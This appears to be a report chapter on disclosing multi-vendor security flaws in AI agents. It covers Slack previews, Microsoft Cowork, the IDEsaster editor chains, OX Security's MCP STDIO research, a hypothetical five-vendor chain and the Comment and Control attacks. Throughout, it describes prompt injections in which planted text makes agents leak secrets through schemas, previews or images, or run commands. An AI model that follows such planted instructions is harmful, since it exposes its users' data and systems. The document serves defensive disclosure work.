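Slack's closest thing to a public reply is in its developer documentation. An older copy of the page on unfurling has no warning about AI. The current version suggests that developers consider disabling previews for messages from a language model, and a separate security guide recommends disabling them by default. Slack therefore accepts that the risk is real, but it leaves developers to disable previews themselves and has not changed its own default.

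The security guide also obscures Slack's part in the attack by saying that "the app" makes the request to the attacker's site. Apps can supply their own previews in Slack, but only for websites they have registered. For any other site, including an attacker's, Slack says it crawls the address itself. A developer who read only the security guide might search their own code for a request that Slack's servers make.

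Slack says it applies special handling to AI-generated URLs in its own AI features to prevent phishing, but it does not say whether this affects previews. PromptArmor quotes no response from Slack, Telegram or Microsoft to its test and doesn't say whether it contacted them before publishing.

Microsoft makes both products in a similar chain that PromptArmor published later in 2026. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Microsoft's office agent, Cowork, follows instructions hidden in a file and sends its user a Teams message containing external images. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images from the attacker's site, using addresses that contain download links for the user's files. Cowork normally asks for approval before it sends a message, but not when the recipient is its own user. The attack worked in all five trials.

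Here a finder had only one company to contact and no dispute between vendors to settle. Even so, PromptArmor treated the leak as a consequence of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and published it to inform users. It did report a separate flaw to Microsoft as a vulnerability, one that let data leave the agent's isolated workspace directly.

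## Code editors and protocol kits: one shared component under many products

The many agents affected by Slack's link previews only sent messages to Slack. Other chains run through a component inside the products themselves, such as a code editor or a software library for MCP. A finder can ask the component's maker for one change or each product's maker for a separate one. The finders in each of two large research projects, published in December 2025 and April 2026, filed more than 30 reports.

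### Old editor features and new agents

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a program for writing, checking and running code. Most makers of AI coding products build on an existing editor, called the base IDE, rather than write one from scratch. Cursor, Windsurf and Amazon's Kiro are modified copies of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, while GitHub Copilot and Roo Code run inside it as extensions. JetBrains makes a rival family of editors and Junie, an agent for them.

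The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent about six months attacking AI code editors and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. He filed more than 30 reports on more than 10 products, and 24 of the flaws had CVE IDs when The Hacker News (2025) covered them. Every product he tested was vulnerable. Marzouk told the site he was most surprised that several of his chains worked on every AI editor he tried.

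In each chain, planted text misleads the agent into using its ordinary tools to trigger a feature of the base IDE, which does the damage. One chain uses remote schemas. Many programs keep their settings in a text format called JSON, and a JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes what the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema to flag mistakes and suggest entries. A misled agent can read a private file, then write a JSON file whose schema address leads to the attacker's site and includes the private data. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the data to that site, much as a link preview in Slack does.

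Schema downloads predate AI agents and were fairly safe while people wrote the files. A stranger's project could make the editor contact the stranger's site, but the address couldn't contain the developer's secrets because the stranger didn't know them. An agent can look up those secrets and put them in the address. Marzouk's explanation is that the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model" (their account of what an attacker might use) and assume that a feature is safe because it has been there for years.

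### How six vendors handled the schema chain

| Product | Response | CVE ID | Flaw in the CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Fix | CVE-2025-49150 | The editor downloaded schemas by default |
| Roo Code | Fix | CVE-2025-53097 | A search tool could read files outside the project |
| JetBrains Junie | Fix | CVE-2025-58335 | A search tool could disclose information |
| GitHub Copilot | Fix | None | |
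| Kiro | Fix | None | |
| Claude Code | Security warning | None | |

The three CVE records describe different steps in the same exploit chain. Cursor ships its own copy of Visual Studio Code, so its developers could change the default for schema downloads themselves, whereas Roo Code's developers only write an extension. Roo Code's record describes a search tool that read files outside the project despite a user's ban, and mentions the schema as the way the data got out. Junie's record also concerns a search tool. A reader comparing the three records could easily miss that they come from the same research.

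The fixes also differ in what they prevent. Cursor's change stops the editor from making the request. Restricting a search tool reduces what the agent can read, but the editor would still download a schema from an attacker's address, so a secret stored inside the project could presumably leak that way.

GitHub and Amazon fixed their products without a CVE ID. A company that tracks its software by CVE ID would therefore learn that it needed a newer version of Cursor but might not learn the same about Copilot or Kiro.

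For Claude Code, Anthropic responded with a warning. Claude Code runs in a command-line window and can connect to a developer's editor, so Anthropic controls how the agent edits files but not the schema feature. Asking the user to approve an edit may not be enough, because according to Roo Code's record, the editor can send the request before the user can refuse.

### Could the maker of the base IDE have fixed it?

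The setting that Cursor changed comes from Visual Studio Code, so Microsoft could change the same default for every product built on the editor. Marzouk's list gives an outcome for each AI product but not for the schema feature in Visual Studio Code itself, so it doesn't show whether he asked Microsoft for that change or how Microsoft answered. Microsoft had reason to know about the problem because its subsidiary GitHub fixed the chain in Copilot. JetBrains was in a similar position because it makes both Junie and the editors that Junie runs in.

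An upstream change that turned off schema downloads by default would also affect developers who don't use AI. Many rely on schemas to catch errors in configuration files and would lose those checks until they turned downloads back on. A less disruptive change would be to download schemas automatically only from well-known sites and ask the user about the rest. Makers of modified copies would still have to add either change to their own versions, and users of other base IDEs would need a separate fix.

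Changing the schema feature would also stop only one of Marzouk's chains. In another, the agent changes the editor's settings to make it run a program the attacker chose. The maker of a base IDE would have to check what an agent could do with each of its features, but the maker of the AI product can restrict which files its agent may change without approval, which could break several chains at once. So there was a good case for writing to the product makers even if Microsoft had been willing to help.

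### A configuration value that starts a program

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a problem in MCP that also starts with a setting and ends with the computer running a program. Here the shared component was a set of official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to their products.

An MCP client can connect to a server over a network or start one on the same computer. The local method is called STDIO, after the standard input and output channels the two programs use to exchange text. To start the server, the client normally reads the name of a program and its arguments, or options, from a configuration file. The SDK passes them to the operating system, which runs the program.

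The SDK doesn't check that the program is an MCP server before running it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that any other program produces an error, but only after it has run. Whoever controls the configuration value can therefore run any command that the application has permission to run.

This does no harm if the developer has written the value. The danger arises when a product lets someone else supply it, and OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways this happened:

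- Some products had a web page where a visitor could add an MCP server, sometimes without logging in.
- Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain programs, but OX could pass a command through the arguments of an allowed one.
- In coding tools, planted text could lead the agent to edit the MCP configuration file.
- DocsGPT and Letta left STDIO off their web pages, but their servers still accepted it in an altered network request.

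OX also tested 11 marketplaces where developers find MCP servers. It submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server, and nine accepted it.

### How OX estimated the reach

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures measure different things, and none is a count of people at risk.

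*Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway to language models), and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building MCP servers). These add up to 152 million, but one installation can count twice because installing FastMCP may also download the SDK. Many of these users will also never give a stranger access to their MCP configuration.

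The servers were found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. flyingpenguin puts their number at 7,374. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, these servers were on public addresses with STDIO active, and OX extrapolated from them to reach 200,000. VentureBeat doesn't explain the ratio OX used, so the larger figure is hard to assess. Having STDIO active on a public machine also doesn't prove that an outsider can change the configuration.

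OX's direct tests are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real customers. They also found 915 public installations of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, that would give any visitor the token needed to add an MCP server. These results show a serious problem in several products, even if the total is much lower than 200,000.

### More than 30 reports

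OX began the research in November 2025 and went through more than 30 disclosure processes before it published on 15 April 2026. The table combines OX's updated advisory with press reports. Most statuses date from April and May 2026.

| Product | CVE ID | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Fixed |
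| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Fixed, according to VentureBeat |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in version 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | No confirmed fix |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | No confirmed fix |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | No confirmed fix |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | No confirmed fix |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | No confirmed fix |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | No confirmed fix |
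| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | No confirmed fix; affects versions up to 4.10.0 |
| LangFlow | None | Partly fixed, according to VentureBeat |
| Letta | None | Fixed on the company's own website |

Some fixes in the table are less certain than they appear. VentureBeat says in one place that Flowise shipped a fix, and in another that Flowise hardened its product but OX could bypass the hardening. OX's main report marks Bisheng as patched, but the advisory still lists all versions as affected and promises an update.

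OX's main report also has ten rows but only nine different IDs, because it gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the error. OX's advisory now gives Jaaz CVE-2026-30616, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms this. The entry rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 (high), whereas OX's main report called it critical.

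The other half of the mix-up is harder to clear up. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) links the ID to Bisheng only on the basis of press coverage. In June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026) gave no severity score and listed the affected product as "Undefined." The link to Bisheng therefore seems to rest on OX's report. An administrator who looked up the ID in either database would not learn which versions of Bisheng to replace.

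All 12 IDs belong to products that use MCP, not to the protocol or its SDKs. This fits a CVE rule on products that use another product's specification unsafely.

Others had found the problem before OX. OX's advisory lists five more CVE IDs for flaws that other people reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one in MCP Inspector, the protocol's own debugging tool, and one in Cursor. Each fix protected one product but did little to warn developers of other products, so the problem kept resurfacing, as httpoxy had.

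### What Anthropic replied

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and repeatedly recommended a change to the protocol. Anthropic declined. OX later told Anthropic it intended to publish, and says Anthropic did not object.

Accounts of the refusal differ on whether Anthropic called the design a secure default. OX's report quotes one word of the reply, "expected." In the questions and answers below it, OX says in its own words that Anthropic considers STDIO's behaviour a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. flyingpenguin prints what appears to be a fuller version of the reply, in which Anthropic calls the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and writes that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default."

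VentureBeat is more careful, noting that "expected" is the only word from Anthropic on the record and that the rest comes from OX. Anthropic published no statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment. The longer quotation matches OX's summary, so it may well be accurate, but nobody outside the exchange can confirm it. Anthropic clearly regarded the behaviour as intended and didn't change it.

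Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic did update its security file to recommend caution with STDIO adapters. The OX researchers said this "didn't fix anything." Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation who otherwise sided with OX, told VentureBeat that the update was a meaningful step.

The maintainers of two libraries built on the SDK gave OX similar "works as designed" answers. FastMCP's cited the MCP specification, and LangChain's said that application developers must check untrusted input. A finder who accepted both replies would take the FastMCP report back to the protocol's maintainers and the LangChain report to application developers.

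Anthropic may also no longer have been the right organisation to ask. It had handed MCP over to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX wrote. Anthropic's engineers still had much influence, but the company could no longer formally change the specification on its own.

### The case for changing the SDKs

OX suggested that developers set a list of permitted commands in advance, so that users could choose only from that list. Alternatively, it proposed that the SDK run arbitrary commands only if developers had set a flag whose name made the danger obvious. According to flyingpenguin, OX also proposed that clients start servers only from a declared manifest and that marketplaces require a verified developer's signature.

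The main argument for an upstream fix is that so many developers made the same mistake. Rees told VentureBeat that once the same failure appears across so many independent products, it is no longer just a developer mistake. The five earlier CVE IDs support his view. The SDK's launch function gives developers no sign that passing it a value from a web form is dangerous, and a warning in the documentation is easy to miss.

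OX also points to Flowise, whose developers knew about the risk and tried to limit it by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters. OX still bypassed these checks in one step. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that leaving the checks to developers doesn't work, but the post also promotes its author's own security gateway for agents, so he has a stake in the argument. OX sells protection as well, and added checks for unsafe STDIO settings to its products after the research.

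The Flowise case is weaker support for an upstream fix than it first appears. The program OX used to get around the filter is a common way of starting MCP servers, so an SDK's list of permitted programs would probably have to include it. OX's method would then work there too, unless the SDK also checked the arguments.

A warning flag has a different limitation, because the SDK can't distinguish text written by a developer from text written by a stranger. The developers of a product like LangFlow, where adding MCP servers is a feature, would have to set the flag to keep the feature working, though they would at least have seen the warning while writing the code. That is a real benefit for a small change, but it is less than the immediate protection for millions of users that OX describes. Every product would also have to adopt the new SDK before its users benefited, as downstream vendors had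 to with OpenSSL.

### The case for leaving the checks to developers

VentureBeat sets out the other side's reasoning. STDIO exists to start programs on the computer where someone configured it. In this view, anyone who can write to the configuration file is already entitled to run commands on that computer. Restricting which programs the protocol can start would either break the feature or move the attack into the program it started. A general standard also has to work for programs its designers have never heard of.

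According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO made a related argument that STDIO is no more dangerous than downloading code with Git or installing a package with npm, a tool for JavaScript software. Both can lead to a stranger's code running on a developer's machine, and developers are used to deciding which sources to trust. Patch Day Alert calls the argument "technically substantive and practically irrelevant," because so many products had already gone wrong.

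ARMO's comparison works well for a developer who installs a server on a laptop, but less well for a public website. No company would let an anonymous visitor install npm packages on its server, yet several of the products in OX's table allowed something very similar. That is also the best reason to expect vendors to fix those products themselves. Only LangFlow can check whether the person adding a server is the owner or a stranger, and only LangFlow can require a login. If its owners had blocked strangers from the page for adding servers, this attack would have failed without any change to the SDK.

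Windsurf is a harder case for Anthropic's position. In OX's demonstration, a developer copies a prompt from a malicious website into Windsurf. When Windsurf fetches the site, it receives hidden instructions, and its agent adds an entry to the MCP configuration file. The program named in that entry then starts without further action by the developer. The idea that anyone who can edit the configuration is entitled to run commands doesn't hold when an agent with permission to edit the file can be made to write what an attacker chooses.

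Windsurf's developers could break the exploit chain by asking the user before starting a new program. Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI all required at least one click, and OX says their makers did not regard the remaining risk as a vulnerability. VentureBeat objects that a click isn't informed consent if the screen shows only a change to a file and not the command that the change will cause to run.

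Only the products' own developers could close most of the holes OX found, so the case for downstream fixes is stronger there. An upstream change makes more sense for products that nobody has written yet. OX had good reason to pursue both, and it would have needed most of its downstream reports even if Anthropic had agreed to the upstream change.

### What has changed since April 2026

MCP had a major revision on 28 July 2026. The main changes in the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) are aimed largely at remote servers. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, and authorisation follows common web standards more closely. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the revision also removed the opening handshake, in which a client and server identified themselves to each other. Removing the handshake doesn't address OX's complaint, because with STDIO the program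 was already running before the handshake began.

The project's security guidance, which reflects the July revision, still places the main checks outside the SDK. Model Context Protocol maintainers describe STDIO in the guidance as "not inherently vulnerable." A client that offers one-click setup of a local server must show the user the exact command, warn that it could be dangerous and get explicit approval. The guidance also recommends running servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer.

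A client that followed those rules would avoid the problem VentureBeat describes, in which a user approves a file edit without seeing the command. The rules would protect a product like LangFlow much less, because a stranger who adds the server through a public web page would also be the one approving the dialog.

The Model Context Protocol project's policy on security reports is just as firm about where the project's responsibility ends. It says that the SDK's STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the separation themselves. The policy also has a procedure for flaws that several SDKs share. The maintainers who receive a report check whether other official SDKs have the same flaw, then try to release fixes and advisories together. If the cause lies in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. A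 finder with an accepted SDK flaw could therefore send one report instead of ten. The procedure doesn't extend to the applications that developers build with the SDKs, where OX did most of its work.

### The finder's workload

| | IDEsaster | MCP STDIO |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About six months | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| Reports | More than 30 | More than 30 |
| CVE IDs | 24 | 12 |
| Shared component | Several features in several base IDEs | One way of starting programs, in all the official SDKs |
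| Request for an upstream fix | None listed for the schema feature | Anthropic declined |

The totals are similar, but the work was different. Marzouk tested several chains on a fairly small group of products, so some vendors received more than one report. He could reuse the idea behind each chain, but he had to find out which steps worked in each product because agents differ in their tools and in what they ask users to approve.

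OX was dealing with one underlying behaviour in a much wider range of products, including websites, libraries and code editors, and it couldn't send every vendor the same report either. Its researchers write that each platform connected to MCP in its own way, so they had to study each one before they could show that a command would run. A report that described only the SDK's behaviour would have been easy to reject, because the SDK's makers considered that behaviour normal.

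OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and kept trying different ways to reach the maintainers, who first acknowledged it directly on 18 March, 66 days later. OX still withholds the names of three affected products in its advisory, so some of the disclosure work continued after publication.

An upstream fix would have helped most with the products that OX never examined. flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on the affected packages. Most of them probably never accept configuration values from untrusted sources, but OX couldn't check them all, and a private message to every maintainer was unlikely to stay private. The maintainers of any vulnerable projects among them had to learn about the problem from the public report on 15 April, at the same time as potential attackers.

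## Deciding who should receive the report

Marzouk and OX Security each wrote to many vendors, mostly about one product at a time. When a chain passes through several companies' products, the finder also has to decide how much of it to tell each company. Sending everyone the whole chain spreads details of unfixed weaknesses. But if a vendor hears only about its own link, it may see only normal behaviour.

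### From links to recipients

A finder can work out the recipients in five steps:

1. Split the chain into links. The attack should fail if any one of them is missing.
2. Name the owner of each link, who isn't always the company whose name is on the product. For example, GitHub sends reports about the Copilot Chat extension in Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which maintains it.
3. Ask what each owner could change without help from the others, and what users would lose.
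4. Find the change that would protect the most users, including people who never update their software.
5. Decide who gets the whole chain. An owner needs all of it if it can't understand the harm or test a fix from its own link. The others need their own link and a short account of the harm.

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses an AI coding client that runs on another company's model. A volunteer's MCP server connects the client to a code platform, and the client can post progress notes to her team's chat platform. A stranger opens an issue containing hidden instructions on one of her public projects. When she asks the client to go through new issues, the model follows the instructions and copies a password from one of her private projects into a link in the next progress note. The chat platform's link preview then sends the password to the stranger's website.

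| Link | Owner | What the owner could change alone | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue containing instructions | Code platform | Let projects hide outsiders' issues from agents | Projects that turn the option on |
| The server returns the issue, then a private file | MCP server's maintainer | Keep public and private projects apart | Users who install the new version |
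| The model follows the instructions | Model provider | Train the model to resist them | Users of every product built on the model, some of the time |
| The client posts the link | Client maker | Turn off previews in its posts, or ask the user first | Everyone who updates the client |
| The platform fetches the link | Chat platform | Turn off previews for apps by default | Everyone whose agent posts through an app |

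As with Slack, the chat platform's change would protect the most people but disrupt harmless apps. The client maker could act much sooner, so it makes sense to ask both to make changes.

Neither change stops the model from following a stranger's instructions. The same instructions could have led the agent to post the password in a public comment on the code platform, where the leak needs no preview. The client maker could block that route too, by asking the user to approve any post once the agent has read private data. Only the client handles the issue, the private file and the outgoing message together, so its maker should get a report of the whole chain.

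| Recipient | What to send | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Client maker | The whole chain, with versions, settings and a log of the agent's tool calls | No previews in its posts, and approval before posting private data |
| Chat platform | A test message whose link contains made-up data, and the website's record of the preview request | No previews for apps by default, or a setting for each channel |
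| MCP server's maintainer | A log in which the server returns a stranger's issue and then a private file | An option to keep public and private projects apart |
| Model provider | The planted text, the model version, and how many attempts succeeded out of how many | Training against this kind of instruction |
| Code platform | The planted issue, and the access that let the agent open a private project | A way to hide outsiders' issues, and easier sign-in for a single project |

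Every report should also describe the final harm in a sentence or two, propose a publication date and mention that the finder is contacting other vendors. Without the description of the harm, a vendor may close the report. GitHub, for example, offers no reward for showing only that outside text can influence Copilot's output. It wants a concrete result, such as data leaking from one repository to another. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report in its May 2026 bug bounty terms, unless the finder needs a chain to demonstrate the impact.

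The shorter reports can leave out most of the other vendors' names. For example, the model provider doesn't need to know which chat platform fetched the link. The finder can send more details if a vendor can't reproduce the problem from its own part, but can't take back details already sent.

### One vendor first, all at once, or a coordinator

The finder could start with the vendor that has the best fix, in this case the client maker. Few people would then know about the chain while it still works. The client maker might also find a mistake in the finder's account before four other companies spend time on it.

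FIRST's variant 8 describes a failure in which a finder tells only one vendor about a flaw in a component that other vendors also use. The other vendors may never hear about the flaw, and customers may not know when it has been fixed. This can happen even to a careful finder, because outsiders can't see every product that contains an open-source library, and if the library's maintainers don't answer, the finder may turn to a company that uses it. FIRST suggests that the first vendor pass the report to the library's publisher or to a coordinator. In the invented chain, the client maker might not think to do this, because the chat platform isn't its supplier.

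FIRST warns vendors that publishing a fix can also reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' components. If the client maker announced that it had turned off previews to prevent leaks, an attacker could try other clients that post to the same platform.

Telling all five vendors at once avoids these problems and gives each the same amount of time. The finder also doesn't have to rely on vendors to tell one another. In variant 3, an upstream vendor fixes a flaw but doesn't inform everyone downstream, sometimes because it doesn't know who they are. The model provider in the example might train a new model to resist the attack without telling the client maker, whose product could keep using the old model.

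Variant 6 describes the same failure between peer vendors. FIRST's example is a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. One DNS program, djbdns, included a protection in 1999, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists. Many other DNS programs still lacked it in 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack. Public discussion clearly hadn't been enough, although it's hard to know whether writing privately to each vendor would have worked better.

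Telling everyone takes more work and makes a leak more likely. The finder has to agree on dates with five companies, any of which could publish early. This is manageable with five vendors but much harder with the 30 or more reports that OX filed.

A coordinator can take over some of that work. FIRST recommends using one particularly when several vendors are involved or a vendor is hard to reach, and notes that a coordinator can add its own analysis when the parties disagree. *Multiparty CVD*, a guide from the long-established US coordination centre CERT/CC, warns that people who discover the same flaw independently can cause confusion and duplicated work. Two finders could easily report the same agent chain to different vendors, and a coordinator who received both reports might notice the overlap.

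But a coordinator is one more organisation that knows the secret, and it needs time to understand the chain. The finder also gives up some control, since a coordinator may publish when its own deadline passes.

For a chain of this size, it seems best for the finder to write first to the client maker and the chat platform, on the same day, because either could stop this leak alone. The finder could then write to the other three vendors once either of the first two has confirmed the leak. A coordinator becomes worth the delay if a vendor doesn't answer or the vendors start to disagree. Before sending anything, the finder should read all five vendors' reporting terms, because agreeing to one vendor's terms can make it harder to tell the others.

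### How many AI vendors accept reports

Some of the five may have no reporting terms at all. Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in security.txt files, which websites use to list security contacts, and on three bug bounty platforms, where companies offer payment for reports. They also searched the web and then checked each company's own site.

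Of the companies, 36% had no reporting channel, 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks.

Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. If a finder's chain involved five companies chosen at random from the sample, there would be only about a one in ten chance that all five had a channel. Real chains often include large companies, so the odds should usually be better. But the sample was based on Gartner's lists, so it probably includes few people like the volunteer who wrote the MCP server, and they may be the hardest to reach privately.

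Piao and colleagues also sorted the vendors by their attitude to AI flaws. They classed 46 as proactive for explaining how to report such flaws. Another 115, classed as silent, took reports but hadn't updated their policies for AI. The other 103, classed as restrictive, were the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that rejected AI reports outright. A silent vendor may still act on a report. For example, Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, but Cursor had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

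The policies rarely covered other companies' components. The researchers extracted 140 mentions of AI flaws from them, and only five concerned the supply chain (four in scope and one out of scope). The researchers recommend that makers of AI applications either forward relevant reports to their model provider or publish which AI services they depend on and direct finders to the right policy. Either step would help a finder reach the model provider in the invented chain, but it would help less with the MCP server, because the developer connected it herself and the client maker may never have heard of it.

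The study covers written policies up to August 2025, so it can't show how companies handle the reports they receive. Some of those policies have since become much more specific about third-party products.

### What vendors accept about third-party products

GitHub's current reward rule for its MCP server would probably exclude the leak Invariant Labs published. To qualify, a finder must show the server returning data, or performing an action, that the user's token should not allow. In Invariant's demonstration, the server did only what the token allowed. A similar leak through GitHub's own coding agent might qualify, because GitHub expects that agent to stay inside the repository it is working on. The finder's chances of a reward would therefore depend on which company's agent made the calls.

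Microsoft has a much broader rule. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (December 2025), it announced that it would consider rewards for any critical vulnerability that directly and demonstrably affects its online services, even if another company or an open-source project owns the code. It also promised to do "whatever it takes" to fix such problems. Finders seem to have responded, as the wider scope has led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

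This would suit a chain that ends in one of Microsoft's services, but a less severe leak might not count as critical. Microsoft is stricter about models. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, finders should report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, and a third party's flaw doesn't normally earn a reward unless it has a qualifying impact on Copilot. A finder who gets Copilot to follow a planted instruction would do better to report what Copilot then did with the user's data than the model's mistake.

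OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information. SecurityWeek adds that the programme also covers flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm. The attack has to work at least half the time. The average attempt in Dziemian and colleagues' competition succeeded far less often, although a finder would normally refine an attack before submitting it. The threshold makes reports easier to check but excludes attacks that work only after repeated tries.

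Anthropic gives users some of the responsibility for what they connect. It describes custom connectors as "unverified third-party services" and tells users to review their permissions and connect only to servers from organisations they trust. This advice is reasonable, but in the invented chain the server was not malicious, and the danger came from an issue written by a stranger.

Google's rules vary by programme. A February 2025 version of its general reward rules excluded some Google-branded websites run by its vendors or partners. A separate programme for AI flaws pays up to $10,000 for leaks of sensitive data from products outside its two main tiers, according to SecurityWeek, and AI integrations in other Google products can qualify. Neither rule is about servers that users connect themselves.

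For flaws in MCP itself, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* directs finders to the private reporting form on the affected GitHub repository. The project also has a Security Interest Group that helps people who have filed a private report reach the right maintainer. Anyone can join the group's Discord channel, so a finder should ask there only for a contact, without describing the flaw. For a flaw in the volunteer's server, the finder would still have to write to the volunteer.

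### Permission to tell another vendor

Even when a channel exists, its conditions can delay a report. In March 2025 the security company Tenable wanted to tell Anthropic about a critical flaw in MCP Inspector. Part of the tool didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run commands on the developer's computer.

Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* includes a timeline of the company's disclosure to Anthropic. On 6 March Tenable asked for a security contact, because its own disclosure policy conflicted with that of HackerOne, the platform that runs Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic asked what the conflict was, and Tenable explained the next day. The next entry is from 19 March, when Tenable asked for an update and Anthropic told it to use HackerOne. Tenable wanted Anthropic to confirm that Tenable's policy would apply, but Anthropic again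 told it to use HackerOne. On 25 March Anthropic confirmed a contact, and Tenable sent the details the next day.

Anthropic acknowledged them at once and confirmed a fix on 13 June. The process took 99 days, and Anthropic didn't have the details for the first 20. This is only Tenable's account, and the timeline doesn't identify the disputed conditions, so they may have had nothing to do with sharing the report. Still, a disagreement about terms can delay a report to a single vendor by weeks. A finder who had the same 20-day delay with five vendors, one after another, would need 100 days just to send the reports.

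In its current bounty terms, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal a vulnerability's existence, or any details, to a third party until Anthropic has given written confirmation. It also says that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services and that it will never try to restrict this.

It's unclear how these two rules apply to a chain. If Anthropic made the client in the invented example, the finder could probably tell the chat platform about its preview setting, because that setting is part of the platform's own service. Sending the platform the whole chain would reveal the client's weakness, so the finder would need Anthropic's confirmation first. This is another reason to write a separate report for each link. A coordinator is presumably a third party too, so a finder who wants to use one should say so before accepting the terms.

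Anthropic's bounty terms give it more freedom, because a finder who submits a report under them allows Anthropic to share the details with third parties as needed to address the flaw. If Anthropic coordinates a fix by another company, it may pay the finder $100. The terms apply only to the bounty programme, and Anthropic has a separate responsible disclosure policy for outside researchers, so a finder who doesn't need the money may want to compare the two.

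OpenAI (2025) asks finders not to share or publicise details while it works on a fix. It promises to keep reports within OpenAI and "relevant partners," but doesn't say whether a finder may contact another affected vendor. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is more helpful to finders whose exploit chain spans several vendors, because it lets them report to the affected vendors, a national response team or another coordinator.

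GitHub has the clearest procedure for passing a report on. Its *Rules of Engagement* let it share the technical substance of a report with an affected third party, but only after it notifies the finder and the third party commits to not taking legal action. It needs written permission to share the finder's name. GitHub also warns that its promise of legal protection doesn't bind other companies, so a finder who tests a chain across five products needs to check five sets of testing rules. OpenAI also requires anyone testing MCP risks to follow third parties' terms.

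When OpenAI and Anthropic find flaws in other people's software, they want more freedom than they give outside finders. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI generally won't take part in bug bounty programmes and prefers to use security email addresses or private reports on GitHub. It also reserves the right to inform government response teams without the vendor's consent. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to notify all affected parties when a problem affects many projects.

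An individual who finds a five-vendor chain needs to contact several parties for the same reasons the companies do, though the companies might reply that they have review procedures and an individual may not. The finder can ask for written permission in the first message, before sending any details, and explain that other companies' products are part of the problem.

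## How vendors pass responsibility to one another

Vendors reject vulnerability reports for good reasons as well as bad ones. A finder who can't tell the two apart may give up on a real flaw, or spend months arguing about something only the user can change.

In most refusals from the 2025 and 2026 cases, the vendor gave one of five reasons: the product works as designed; the user approved the action or chose unsafe settings; another product is at fault or the attack is outside the vendor's threat model; the vendor already knows about the flaw or can't reproduce it; or the product is retired. A vendor can also accept a report, and pay for it or fix the flaw, without ever telling its users. In the Comment and Control case, three vendors responded quite differently to the same kind of attack.

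### Comment and Control

The GitHub Actions service runs a project's automated jobs, such as tests, when something happens in its repository. Some projects use it to start an AI agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. These jobs often have access to secrets, such as the key that lets the agent use its model.

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that he could control one of these agents through the title of a pull request. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the idea on agents from Google and GitHub. Guan published the results on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control*. The name is a play on "command and control," the term for the outside servers that attackers normally use to direct a break-in. This attack needs no such server, because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel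 through GitHub.

| Product | Where the instructions were | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Asked whether the attack could expose credentials | $100, severity raised from 9.3 to 9.4, a partial block and a warning in the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
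| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Closed the report | Reopened it and paid $500 |

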